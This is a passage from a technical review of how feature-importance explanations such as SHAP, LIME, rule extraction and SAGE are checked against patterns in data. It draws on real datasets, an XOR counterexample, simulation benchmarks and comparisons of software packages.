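The researchers used two small public datasets. The Titanic data cover 891 passengers, with survival as the outcome and seven features: ticket class, sex, age, number of siblings or spouses aboard, number of parents or children aboard, fare and port of embarkation. The Pima data cover 768 female patients, with a diabetes diagnosis as the outcome and eight medical measurements as features. For each dataset, they trained a neural network with three hidden layers and a decision tree at most five levels deep on 80% of the records.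 They explained the network with SHAP and the tree with its built-in importances, which add up how much each feature's splits reduce uncertainty about the class.

| Dataset | Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Explanation | Correlation with mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Neural network | 0.813 | 0.783 | SHAP | 0.607 |
| Titanic | Decision tree | 0.841 | 0.776 | Tree importance | 0.642 |
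| Pima | Neural network | 0.789 | 0.727 | SHAP | 0.952 |
| Pima | Decision tree | 0.822 | 0.779 | Tree importance | 0.761 |

Salgado and colleagues call the agreement moderate on the Titanic data and strong on the Pima diabetes data. Every method ranks sex and ticket class high for the Titanic, and glucose and body mass index high for Pima.

Chance could account for some of this agreement. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven features, 420 (8.3%) have a correlation of at least 0.607 with a given ranking. By the usual 5% standard, the SHAP result on the Titanic data is indistinguishable from a random order, and so is the tree's, at 6.9%. Only 23 of the 40,320 orders of eight features reach 0.952, so chance is a poor explanation for the SHAP result on the Pima data. But this rules out only a completely random ranking. A model that identified the two or three strongest predictors and ordered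 the rest badly could pass the same test.

Salgado and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and list better statistical tests as future work. Each correlation comes from one split of the data and one trained model, so the paper can't show how much it would change with another split. The models were also trained on most of the records used to compute the reference answers. Two datasets with one network each are enough to demonstrate the method, but they provide little evidence of how well SHAP recovers patterns in data generally.

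In a dataset with two outcome groups, ranking features by the size of Δ gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their ordinary correlation with the outcome. Δ can detect only a shift in a feature's average. If a condition is dangerous at both low and high blood pressure, the two groups could have the same average blood pressure, and Δ would miss the relationship. The port of embarkation has three unordered values, so its Δ depends on which numbers the analyst assigns to the ports. Because the ranking ignores the sign of Δ, a model that had learned a strong relationship backwards could still score well.

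Agreement with this reference doesn't measure model quality. On the Pima data, the neural network had the higher rank correlation but the lower test accuracy, although the comparison also involves two different explanation methods. On the Titanic data, Salgado and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned how age, sex and class combine, which a one-feature statistic cannot show. If so, the lower correlation reflects a limit of the reference and not necessarily a fault in the explanation.

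### A correct explanation with a correlation of −1

An invented dataset shows how wrong a one-feature reference can be. It has 400 rows and three features, each 0 or 1. The outcome is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The third feature, x₃, is not in the formula but matches the outcome in 60% of the rows for each combination of x₁ and x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Outcome | Rows with x₃ = 0 | Rows with x₃ = 1 |
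|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Half of the rows with outcome 1 have x₁ = 1, and so do half of the rows with outcome 0, so the mean difference for x₁ is zero. The same is true for x₂. The average of x₃ is 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.49, so its standardized difference is about 0.41. The reference therefore ranks x₃ first, with x₁ and x₂ tied for last.

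Now take a perfect model that computes x₁ XOR x₂. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half of the rows on average, and each change makes the prediction wrong, so the permutation importance of x₁ is 0.5. The importance of x₂ is also 0.5, and that of x₃ is 0. This ranking is the exact reverse of the reference. With tied features given their average rank, the Spearman correlation is −1. (The short formula with d² holds only without ties, so this value is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.)

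The explanation accurately describes the model, which predicts the outcome correctly. Resampling would not reveal the problem, because the 95% interval for the mean difference of x₃ is roughly 0.2 to 0.6, well above zero, and more data would only narrow it.

Using statistics that combine several features fixes the problem with the test. One such statistic is computed by grouping the rows by their values on a set of features, predicting the most common outcome in each group, and counting the errors.

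| Features used for grouping | Share of rows predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| None, x₁ alone or x₂ alone | 0.5 |
| x₃ alone | 0.4 |
| x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃ | 0.4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

Removing either x₁ or x₂ from the full set raises the error from 0 to 0.4, while removing x₃ changes nothing. The new reference scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and their rank correlation with the permutation importances is +1. These scores measure conditional importance, one of the estimands defined earlier, using error rates computed by counting rows.

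Counting works here because each cell has 100 rows. Splitting each of the eight Pima features at its median would give 256 cells for 768 patients, or an average of three per cell. With three rows per cell, the most common outcome matches 75% of the rows on average, even if the outcomes are coin flips. The analyst can avoid this inflated match rate by choosing the predicted outcome from half of the records and counting errors in the other half, but sparse cells would still give poor predictions. A more practical reference uses only pairs or triples of features, because with larger sets the lookup table becomes a fitted model with its own errors.

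Pairs of features can also be uninformative. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) studies outcomes that depend on whether the number of odd values among several hidden features is odd or even. XOR is the case with two features. With three, no single feature or pair gives any information about the outcome. A greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, has nothing to guide its first choice. It found the right set in seven of 120 runs with two or more hidden features, while a search that examined combinations of features succeeded in every run.

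They also built a "Synergy Trap", in which one extra feature is useful alone and the others are useful only together. In 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features, greedy search picked the extra feature and then stopped.

These functions were designed to defeat a greedy search, which appears to do better on real data. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 features, each reduced to two values, and looked for the sets of up to five features that best determined the networks' predictions. Greedy search found the best possible set in 211 of 270 runs, and the combination search found it in 246. They scored each set by the probability that two random inputs with the same values on the chosen features get different predictions, and greedy search was never more than 0.018 above the lowest possible score. This is some evidence that pure interactions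 are uncommon, but it's less reassuring for mean differences, because a greedy search considers each new feature together with those already chosen, while a mean difference considers every feature alone.

### Rules from the labels and rules from the predictions

Rules can express combinations directly, for example "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then the outcome is 1". Coverage and precision describe how well a rule fits. Coverage is the share of all records that meet the rule's conditions, and precision is the share of those records that belong to the class in the rule.

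The class can come from the recorded label or from the model's prediction. Suppose a rule covers 120 of 1,000 rows and matches the label in 90 of them and the model's prediction in 114. Coverage is 12% either way, but precision is 75% against the labels and 95% against the predictions, so the rule describes the model much better than it describes the data. If the outcome has two classes, the model must be wrong on between 24 and 36 of the 120 rows. The gap between the two precisions therefore shows that the model departs from the data on the rows the rule covers.

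Developers of rule explanations normally measure precision against the model's predictions rather than the true labels, so a reported precision of 95% usually describes the model. Verma and Gupta (2021) define precision this way in *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, and *CFIRE* (2025) also requires agreement with the black box's output. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports the model's accuracy alongside the fidelity of its rules so that readers don't mistake fidelity for agreement with the true labels.

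To obtain a reference from the data, the analyst runs a rule-mining algorithm on the labels. Apriori, a standard choice, finds every combination of conditions that holds for at least a chosen share of the records. The analyst keeps the combinations that mostly occur with one class. Running the same algorithm on the model's predictions instead of the labels gives an explanation of the model. Verma and Gupta use it this way as a baseline for their method, MAGIX.

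High precision means little if one class is common. If 75% of the 1,000 labels belonged to the rule's class, we would expect 120 randomly chosen rows to match the 75% precision above. Verma and Gupta illustrate the problem with three rules for class 0 and a model that predicts class 0 for 1,600 of 2,000 records.

| Rule | Covered records in class 0 | Covered records in class 1 | Precision | F₁ score | Mutual information |
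|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.545 | 0.118 |
| B | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0 |
| C | 1,000 | 400 | 0.71 | 0.667 | 0.118, counted as negative |

The F₁ score, which combines precision with the share of the class that a rule captures, puts the rules in the wrong order. Rule B does no better than a random selection of records, and the records under rule C are less likely than average to be in class 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a rule applies reduces uncertainty about the class. It is zero for B, and Verma and Gupta make it negative for rules like C. But when they built sets of 20 rules with each score, the sets reproduced similar shares of the model's predictions on nine of ten datasets. On the tenth, a forest-cover dataset, the shares were 72% with mutual information and 46% with F₁.

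Comparing the wording of the two sets of rules is too strict, since "age over 50" and "age at least 51" are the same rule when ages are in whole years. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) tests whether explanations recover rules planted in language models, and it also checks whether the extracted rules apply to the same cases as the planted one. For tabular data, the analyst can check this by computing the Jaccard index between the rows covered by each set of rules.

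However, rules based on different features can cover the same rows. In an example from Verma and Gupta, a model predicts that two Californians, aged 27 and 31, will repay their loans and that two Texans, aged 21 and 22, will default. The rules "over 25" and "from California" fit these predictions equally well. The model may use only the state, but no comparison of the rules on these four rows can show that.

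To test for this, Verma and Gupta created artificial records by drawing each feature's value separately, which breaks the link between features such as age and state. On a dataset of Wi-Fi signal strengths, 20 MAGIX rules reproduced 94.6% of the model's predictions on ordinary records and 64.3% on the artificial ones. On a dataset of car ratings, the figures were 94.1% and 93.3%. The car dataset contains every combination of its six features exactly once, so it has no links to break. They interpret a fall as a sign that the rules contain patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. This is a fault if the aim is fidelity but not if the aim is data consistency, because the rule about age is true of the recorded applicants even if the model ignores age.

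### Why a rule can hold on a sample and fail on the full dataset

The full dataset matters because a rule with no exceptions in a sample may have many in the rest of the data. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez show this in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) with four binary features. The full dataset has one row for each of the 16 combinations of values, and the sample has seven of those rows. The row in which all four features are 1 has outcome 1, and they look for the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee that outcome.

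| Conditions | Rows with outcome 1, sample | Rows with outcome 1, full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 8 |
| x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Only the simplest rule, which has the most support in the sample, fails on the full dataset. For each row with a different outcome, the method for finding such rules lists the features that differ from the target row. A valid rule must include at least one feature from each list, or it would also cover the contradicting row. In the sample, x₁ appears in every list, so it is sufficient alone. The full dataset contains the row 1, 0, 1, 1 with outcome 0, which differs from the target only in x₂, so every valid rule must include x₂.

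Adding rows to a sample can create exceptions to a rule but can't remove existing ones, so rules computed from a sample may need more conditions as the data grow. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call such rules optimistic.

A decision tree trained on the seven rows also shows how a model can differ from the data. The rule "if x₁ = 1, the output is 1" correctly describes the tree's predictions across all 16 combinations, but in the full dataset it is wrong for three of the eight cases with x₁ = 1.

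If a rule covers m randomly drawn rows with no exceptions, the analyst can be 95% confident that its true precision is at least 0.05^(1/m). This lower limit is 37% for three rows and 97.5% for 120. It applies only if the analyst chose the rule before looking at the data. If the analyst picked the best of 10,000 candidates, dividing 0.05 by 10,000 corrects for the selection and lowers the limit for 120 rows to 90%.

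Some recent methods build this kind of limit into the search. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) treats explanations as if-then rules learned from examples, with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. Given enough examples, the chosen rule is very likely nearly as good as the best rule of its type, measured over the whole distribution. Koriche and Bounia prove a similar guarantee for their sets of features.

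They also argue that a sample covers too little of the input space to reveal how a model works. Twenty features with two values each have over a million combinations, so 1,000 records cover less than 0.1% of them. Their method therefore queries the model on new inputs that it selects. Its guarantee concerns the model and assumes that the features are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for much real data. The data can't be queried on new inputs, because nobody can look up the true outcome for a patient who was never recorded, so the size of the full dataset remains a hard limit on any reference for data consistency.

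### Explanations as predictors of the labels

An analyst can use the explanation itself to predict the recorded outcomes, instead of calculating a pattern from the records. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) train a second model to approximate a neural network's predictions as a sum of curves, one per feature. These curves are the explanation. They compare the sum with the network's output to measure fidelity, and with the true outcomes of new records to measure what they call accuracy.

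The two scores can move in opposite directions. For a loan dataset, they explained a small and a large network. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Network's error on the labels | Explanation's error against the network | Explanation's error on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (8 hidden units) | 2.71 | 1.15 | 2.82 |
| Large (two layers of 512) | 1.91 | 1.74 | 2.35 |

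The explanation of the small network is more faithful but predicts the outcomes less well, because it copies a weaker model. An explanation can also predict better than the network it explains, because a sum of smooth curves can leave out some of the network's mistakes. On credit data from FICO, an explanation of the small network separated good and bad outcomes slightly better than the network did, with an area under the curve of 79.6 against 79.1, where 50 is chance.

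An explanation can predict the labels well even when its individual curves are wrong. If two features are nearly identical, the analyst can move part of one curve to the other and leave the sum almost unchanged. An explanation can also predict badly because a sum of separate curves can't represent interactions between features. This is at least part of the reason that, on the bicycle rental data, the explanation had an error of 0.98 while the large network had an error of 0.38.

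Tan and colleagues checked a single curve more directly. They added 1.0 to the rental outcome in every record with humidity between 55 and 65, then trained a new network. They still didn't know the true relationship, but they knew how they had changed it. The new humidity curve showed the expected bump.

### Synthetic flights that imitate real ones

In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) set out to build a dataset they could share without revealing confidential records. They started with 7.6 million European flights, with 42 features and take-off delay as the outcome, and grouped the flights into six clusters. They picked 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 altered copies of each flight, or 180,000 copies in total. To alter the copies, they added random changes with an average of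 zero to the numerical features and left the categories alone. They then gave each copy a random delay from its cluster's range.

Each feature's distribution is similar in the synthetic and original data. The numerical features scored about 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different). This comparison doesn't test whether the synthetic data keeps the relationships among features or between features and the delay. Because the delays are random within each cluster's range, the synthetic data can preserve differences between clusters but lose most of the pattern within them.

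The reference importances come from additive case-based reasoning. It predicts a flight's delay from the three most similar flights and divides the prediction among the features in proportion to each feature's value times a weight. SHAP's rankings agreed with this reference slightly better than LIME's, with average scores of 0.852 and 0.844 out of 1. SHAP also had the same top five features as the reference, while LIME had three of them.

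Islam and colleagues describe the result as ground truth, but the weights are the built-in importances of the boosted-tree model that SHAP and LIME were explaining. The reference therefore comes from the model, even though the records imitate real data. It also depends on the units, since recording one feature in seconds instead of minutes would multiply its part of the calculation by 60. A small advantage for SHAP on this test is weak evidence that it recovers the causes, or even the correlates, of real delays.

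### Chess positions

Chess games are real data with known rules. *Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022) uses 30 million positions from games on the website Lichess, with equal numbers of no check, check and checkmate. A program that applies the rules of chess marked the squares that explain each position's label. In a checkmate, these squares hold the pieces whose removal would end the checkmate. In a position without check, they are the squares that the opponent controls, since the king isn't on any of them.

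A neural network learned to classify the positions with 99% accuracy. In one closely examined checkmate, four explanation methods highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns that were also essential. The network may have relied mainly on a queen near the king, or the methods may have missed its use of the pawns. Comparing the explanations with the rules of chess can't show which is true.

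The methods' average results depend heavily on which score is used. Two of the methods blank out parts of the board and record how the network's output changes, which needs no access to its internals. For checkmates, their average correlation with the marked squares was about 0.95, far higher than for any other method. This is unsurprising, because the program found which pieces to mark by removing them in much the same way. By average Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the numbers, these two methods ranked in the middle of the eight, and three others were closer to the marked squares.

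For positions without check, the correlations were close to zero for most methods. Mücke and Pfahler call their reference "near ground truth" because a position can have several valid explanations. The absence of check follows either from the squares the opponent controls or from the fact that no piece attacks the king. A network could use either and classify every position correctly, so a low score against one doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

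## Simulated data: do importance rankings and directions match?

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the formula that generates the data, then draws records from it. The researcher can calculate the exact importance of every feature from that formula, which is not possible for real data such as records of diabetes patients or flight delays. The model is trained only on the records, so comparing its explanation with the calculated importances tests data consistency. The researcher can also repeat the test on hundreds of new datasets to measure how often explanations are wrong.

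However, the designer has to choose every property of the data. Wang and colleagues varied four properties and generated one dataset for each of the 81 combinations. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen defined 48 scenarios and generated 50 datasets for each.

| Choice | What it tests | 81-dataset design | 48-scenario design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Whether irrelevant features get credit | 10, 20 or 30, all in the formula | 10 or 50, of which 60% are unrelated to the outcome |
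| Correlation | Whether the model can tell similar features apart | One pair, at 0, 0.5 or 1 | Two or ten pairs, at 0, 0.5 or 0.9 |
| Nonlinearity | Curved effects | 0, 5 or 10 squared terms | Linear, threshold or mixed curves |
| Interactions | Effects that need two features | 0, 5 or 10 products | None, or products only |
| Noise | Whether weak effects remain visible | Standard deviation of 0.1 | 20% of the outcome's variance |
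| Number of records | Chance variation between samples | 5,000 | 200 or 1,000 |

The two designs differ most in noise. In the 81 datasets, the outcome is 1 if a weighted sum of features plus noise is positive. Even in the smallest of these datasets, noise typically accounts for only about 0.3% of the sum's variance. Every feature is also in the formula, so this design cannot test whether an explanation assigns importance to irrelevant features.

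### Early benchmarks

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) released XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic datasets for testing local explanations. An exact Shapley value requires the model's average output for every subset of known features, and ten features have 1,024 subsets. For most subsets, few records in a real dataset share the same values of the known features, so the averages are unreliable. XAI-Bench draws the features from known distributions, such as the multivariate normal, so it can calculate the averages exactly. Users can set the correlation between features or configure a dataset to resemble a real one.

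One of the library's five metrics is the correlation between an explanation's weights for a record and the trained model's exact Shapley values. Those values are computed from the simulation's feature distribution and the model's function, so a perfect score shows that the explanation is faithful to the model, even if the model is wrong about the outcome.

OpenXAI (2022), by Chirag Agarwal, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, added a synthetic data generator, real datasets, trained models and 22 metrics. It also evaluates local explanations, mostly for how well they describe a fitted model. Both libraries remain useful for testing fidelity. To test data consistency, newer simulations instead take the reference from the formula that generated the outcomes.

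### Direction and strength

Wang and colleagues test the two kinds of conclusions business researchers most often draw from SHAP and LIME. One is about direction, such as that more peer influence leads to more app downloads. The other is about strength, such as that peer influence matters more than income.

The simulated data describe 5,000 phone users, some of whom download an app. The formula for downloading multiplies ten standardized features by coefficients and adds them up, so the coefficients are directly comparable. Privacy concern has the largest coefficient in magnitude (−2.0), followed by technical skill (1.2) and peer influence (0.8). Boosted trees trained on these data predicted about 72% of the test cases correctly, but SHAP ranked peer influence first. A likely reason is that privacy concern and technical skill have a correlation of 0.63 but opposite effects, so these partly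 cancel. Privacy concern also varies little, because the formula that generates it gives about 83% of users the maximum score.

Direction alignment measures how often an explanation gets the sign of a change right. The researcher takes a record, moves feature j by a step δ, and leaves the other features unchanged. Let e be the explanation's value for feature j and let G be the true function. The two changes to compare are

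e(x with x_j + δ) − e(x) and G(x with x_j + δ) − G(x).

The explanation passes if its change has the same sign as the true change. If the true change is negligible, the explanation passes only if its change is also small. Direction alignment is the share of tests passed across all records and steps, so it runs from 0 to 1. For SHAP, e is the feature's Shapley value. For LIME, the change in the explanation is the feature's coefficient in the local linear model times δ.

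Strength alignment is the Spearman correlation between two importance rankings. The test for SHAP applies global SHAP to the trained model to get one ranking and to the true function to get the other. The test for LIME does the same with LIME.

For each of the 81 datasets, Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of model, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, and explained the one with the best validation performance. They summarized each dataset by its average over the five features ranked highest in the explanation.

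Average agreement was high, and SHAP did better than LIME overall. Even for LIME, mean direction alignment was at least 0.9 at all but the largest step size tested. But in some datasets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell as low as about 0.5. LIME's result is worse, because guessing would also get about half of the directions right. SHAP's 0.5 is a rank correlation, which still indicates some agreement, although a random ordering of ten features would do at least as well about 7% of the time.

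To study the effect of accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained boosted trees with different settings and amounts of data until each dataset had three models in each of four accuracy bands between 70% and 90%. Moving up one band (0.05 in accuracy) was associated with an average gain of 0.104 in SHAP's direction alignment. But equally accurate models often ranked the features differently, so high accuracy did not guarantee a correct explanation.

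Correlation between features lowered alignment more than any other data property tested. Nonlinear terms and interactions also lowered it, while the number of features made almost no difference.

Computing the explanations more carefully didn't remove the failures. SHAP averages over a background sample of records, and enlarging this sample from 500 to 2,000 made no significant difference. The evidence for LIME is unclear because the paper's main text reports that averaging over several random seeds improved both strength and direction alignment, while its appendix reports that strength alignment rose and direction alignment fell.

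### What the SHAP reference assumes

Strength alignment relies on SHAP's definition of importance, because the reference is SHAP applied to the true function. A model that learned the function perfectly would score 1, whether or not SHAP measures the kind of importance the analyst cares about.

In the earlier near-copy example, the outcome was Y = A + 0.5B + noise, and A′ had a correlation of 0.95 with A but was not in the formula. The usual interventional form of SHAP, applied to this formula, gives A about 0.80, B about 0.40 and A′ zero. Conditional importance ranks B first, then A, then A′, while Shapley importance ranks A first, then A′, then B. An explanation that matched the SHAP reference exactly would therefore have a rank correlation of only 0.5 with either of the other two rankings. This makes high strength alignment weak evidence for an analyst who wants to know, for example, whether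 one more measurement is worth its cost.

Direction alignment avoids this circularity by using the true change in the outcome as its reference, but it can give a perfect model with exact SHAP values a score below 1. Suppose that y = x₁ + x₁x₂, where the features are independent with a standard normal distribution, and that the model has learned this formula exactly. Moving x₁ by δ changes y by δ(1 + x₂). SHAP divides the product equally between the two features, so the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂/2, which changes by δ(1 + x₂/2). The two changes have opposite signs when x₂ is between −2 and −1, which happens in 13.6% of records, so the direction alignment of x₁ is about 0.86. Some of the harm that Wang and colleagues attribute to interactions may come from how SHAP divides them between features.

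The correlation result also needs a qualification. According to the published procedure, each dataset has only one pair of correlated features. Real datasets often have many correlated features, so the simulations may understate the problem in practice. But in 27 of the 81 datasets, the correlation strength is 1, which makes one feature an exact copy of another. If the formula contains 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂ and the two features are identical, the data are the same as if it contained 0.5x₁ alone. The reference ranking still uses the separate coefficients of x₁ and x₂, which no method could recover from any number of records.

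### Four roles for features

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen calculate a separate reference for each of the four estimands rather than relying on one definition of importance. They pair LOCO with conditional importance, single-feature models with marginal importance, and conditional SAGE with Shapley importance. None of the three methods corresponds to structural importance, so they test how well all three identify the features the formula needs.

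Each feature has one of four roles. A signal feature is in the formula. A redundant feature is paired with a signal feature, and the formula uses the average of the two. A proxy is correlated with a signal feature but is not in the formula. A null feature is unrelated to everything else. The datasets with 10 features have two signal features, one redundant feature, one proxy and six null features, and those with 50 have five times as many of each.

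The next table shows the correct importances, in units of variance, for the linear formula when the correlation within each pair is 0.9. They follow from the study's formulas.

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with a proxy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Each member of a redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LOCO should give the proxy a score of zero, but the other two methods should not. LOCO should also give both members of a redundant pair scores near zero, even though both are in the formula, because either one can nearly replace the other.

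The study compares two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with boosted trees and a linear model. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. The analyst gives it labelled records along with the cases to predict, and it makes the predictions without changing its weights. The boosted trees come from the widely used programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The linear model is an elastic net, a regression with penalties that shrink its coefficients.

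Spearman correlation scores the ranking, and two other measures score the rest. The F₁ score checks whether the method found the right features. If k features have a correct importance above zero, the researchers take the k features with the highest estimates and calculate

F₁ = 2 × (features in both sets) / (total size of the two sets).

Both sets have k features, so this equals the top-k overlap described earlier. Using k favors the method somewhat, because an analyst with real data wouldn't know it.

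The normalized error measures differences in relative size. The researchers divide each list of importances by the sum of its absolute values to get shares, then take the root mean squared difference between the two lists. Suppose the correct shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the estimated importances are 12, 6, 0 and 2. The estimated shares are then 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, and the normalized error is about 0.12.

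### Where foundation models beat boosted trees

The following averages are for the nonlinear formula, which combines squares, sine waves, absolute values and straight lines. Each range covers the three boosted-tree programs. The Shapley results come only from datasets with ten features, because SAGE required too much computation with 50.

| Estimand and measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
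|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, F₁ | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 | 0.549 |
| Marginal, rank correlation | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809–0.868 | −0.028 |
| Marginal, normalized error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 | 0.139 |
| Conditional, F₁ | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903–0.908 | 0.517 |
| Conditional, rank correlation | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743–0.779 | 0.210 |
| Conditional, normalized error | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.027–0.031 | 0.163 |
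| Shapley, F₁ | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.896–0.906 | 0.485 |
| Shapley, rank correlation | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 | −0.039 |
| Shapley, normalized error | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057–0.061 | 0.207 |

The foundation models clearly do better on marginal importance. For conditional importance, they rank the features better and estimate relative sizes more accurately, but are no better at finding the right features. For Shapley importance, the differences are too small to matter. Shares are larger on average when there are only ten features, so the higher normalized errors in the Shapley rows don't show that SAGE is less accurate than LOCO.

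Part of the advantage on marginal importance probably arises because boosted trees tuned with all the features present can overfit when they have only one. The effect is clear for the formula made only of products, where every feature's correct marginal importance is zero. For that formula, the sum of the absolute estimates divided by the variance of the outcome averaged 0.07 for TabPFN-3, 0.32 for TabICLv2, and between 1.7 and 6.5 for the boosted trees. Retuning the trees for each set of features might narrow the gap considerably.

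Boosted trees clearly did best in one setting, with products only, 1,000 records, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9. Their average F₁ score for conditional importance was about 0.75, compared with 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2. Ten of the 15 features to find belong to redundant pairs, and each of these ten is worth only about 1% of the explainable variance. The F₁ score penalizes missing one of them as much as missing a major feature.

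The elastic net did about as well as any other model on the linear formula but failed where its assumptions were wrong. When the formula contained only products, its F₁ score for conditional importance was 0.365, about what choosing features at random would achieve. LOCO was measuring the importance of features to a model that had learned almost nothing there.

More accurate models did not always give better importance scores. With products only, TabPFN-3's error above the unavoidable noise was 22% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40% for CatBoost, but CatBoost had a slightly higher F₁ score for conditional importance (0.829 against 0.819). This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that accuracy helps but is not sufficient.

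Some low rank correlations result more from the reference than from the models. On the linear formula, TabPFN-3 predicted almost perfectly, but its average rank correlation for Shapley importance was 0.733. This correlation leaves out the null features, so datasets with ten features have only four to rank, and the two redundant ones are exactly tied. Estimates that break the tie but order everything else correctly score 0.95. When the feature correlation is 0.9, the correct importance values are 0.60, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.41, so small errors can change the order.

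The researchers also gave SAGE the true distribution of the missing features, an advantage it would lack in practice. The study therefore does not measure the error from estimating that distribution.

### How much data is enough

A smaller study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024), tested two Shapley-based methods, SAGE and Shapley effects, for validity and reliability. A method is valid if it selects the right features, and reliable if it selects much the same features when the data change slightly. Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output among its features and do not use the recorded outcomes.

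The researchers used four synthetic datasets, each with two outcome classes. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset and selected the k features with the highest scores, where k was the true number of relevant features. They then counted how often the selection was exactly right. They measured reliability with a stability score and regard values above 0.75 as excellent.

They measure the amount of data in events per variable, which is the number of records in the smaller class divided by the number of features. A dataset with 20 features and 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, has five events per variable.

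| Model | Events per variable | Correct set found | Stability, SAGE | Stability, Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | Not consistently | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 18 | More often | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| XGBoost | 100 | Almost never | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 200 | Most of the time | 0.81 | 0.83 |

XGBoost separated the two classes perfectly in both of its datasets, with an average area under the curve of 1.0 on the test data. In the dataset with 100 events per variable, the explanations still almost never identified the six features that generated the outcome, so a perfect test score does not guarantee that an importance ranking has found them.

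Global SHAP rarely found the correct set even with 200 events per variable, and its stability was 0.69. Shapley effects did well although they also ignore the recorded outcomes, so ignoring them can't by itself explain global SHAP's poor results.

Stability can also be misleading by itself. With five events per variable, the most stable method was a greedy selection procedure included for comparison. Its stability score was 0.88, but it did not consistently find the right features, so it was often making the same mistakes.

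The thresholds of 18 and 200 are not general rules. For logistic regression, the researchers raised the number of events per variable by using a dataset with 14 features instead of 53. For XGBoost, they made the classes more balanced. These changes can also make the problem easier or harder in other ways, and four datasets from two data-generating processes aren't enough to separate the causes.

### Checking the software

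A correct method can still give a wrong answer if its software has errors. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) introduces a package for the programming language R and compares its importance scores with those from four existing packages. In one simulation, the outcome is Y = 2x₁ + x₃ + noise. The feature x₂ is correlated with x₁ but is not in the formula, and x₄ is unrelated to everything. The researchers generated 5,000 records, trained the models on two-thirds of them, and repeated this 25 times.

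The packages gave almost identical scores for permutation importance and for conditional permutation importance. One package's scores differed in size but gave the same ranking, probably because it measures error on a different scale. The packages also agreed closely on marginal and conditional SAGE. These results suggest that the packages compute the same quantities, but they don't show that the quantities are correct, since five packages could all correctly implement the same misleading method.

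The tutorial examples in the same paper come closer to a test against the truth. There, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and the correct conditional importance of both x₂ and x₄ is zero. With a random forest, LOCO gave these two features scores of only 0.002 and 0.004, but its significance test rejected zero importance for both, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻³³ after correction for multiple testing. A test based on conditional permutation with knockoffs correctly did not reject zero importance for either feature, with p-values of 0.11 and 0.40.

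The forest's default settings are a likely cause of the false positives. At each split, the software considers a random subset of features whose size is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. That is two of four features in the full model but only one of three after any feature is removed. The reduced forest performs worse because it has less choice at each split, and LOCO attributes the difference to the missing feature. With well over a thousand test records, even a tiny difference of this kind is statistically significant.

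The packages agreed less on the real bicycle rental data. Two of them gave different conditional importances to the year and to whether a day was a working day. Both packages drew replacement values from a normal distribution, although these features are categories coded as whole numbers. Burk and colleagues think small differences in how the packages draw these values explain the disagreement. The simulated features were normally distributed, so the simulation could not have revealed the problem.

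### Two groups with different explanations

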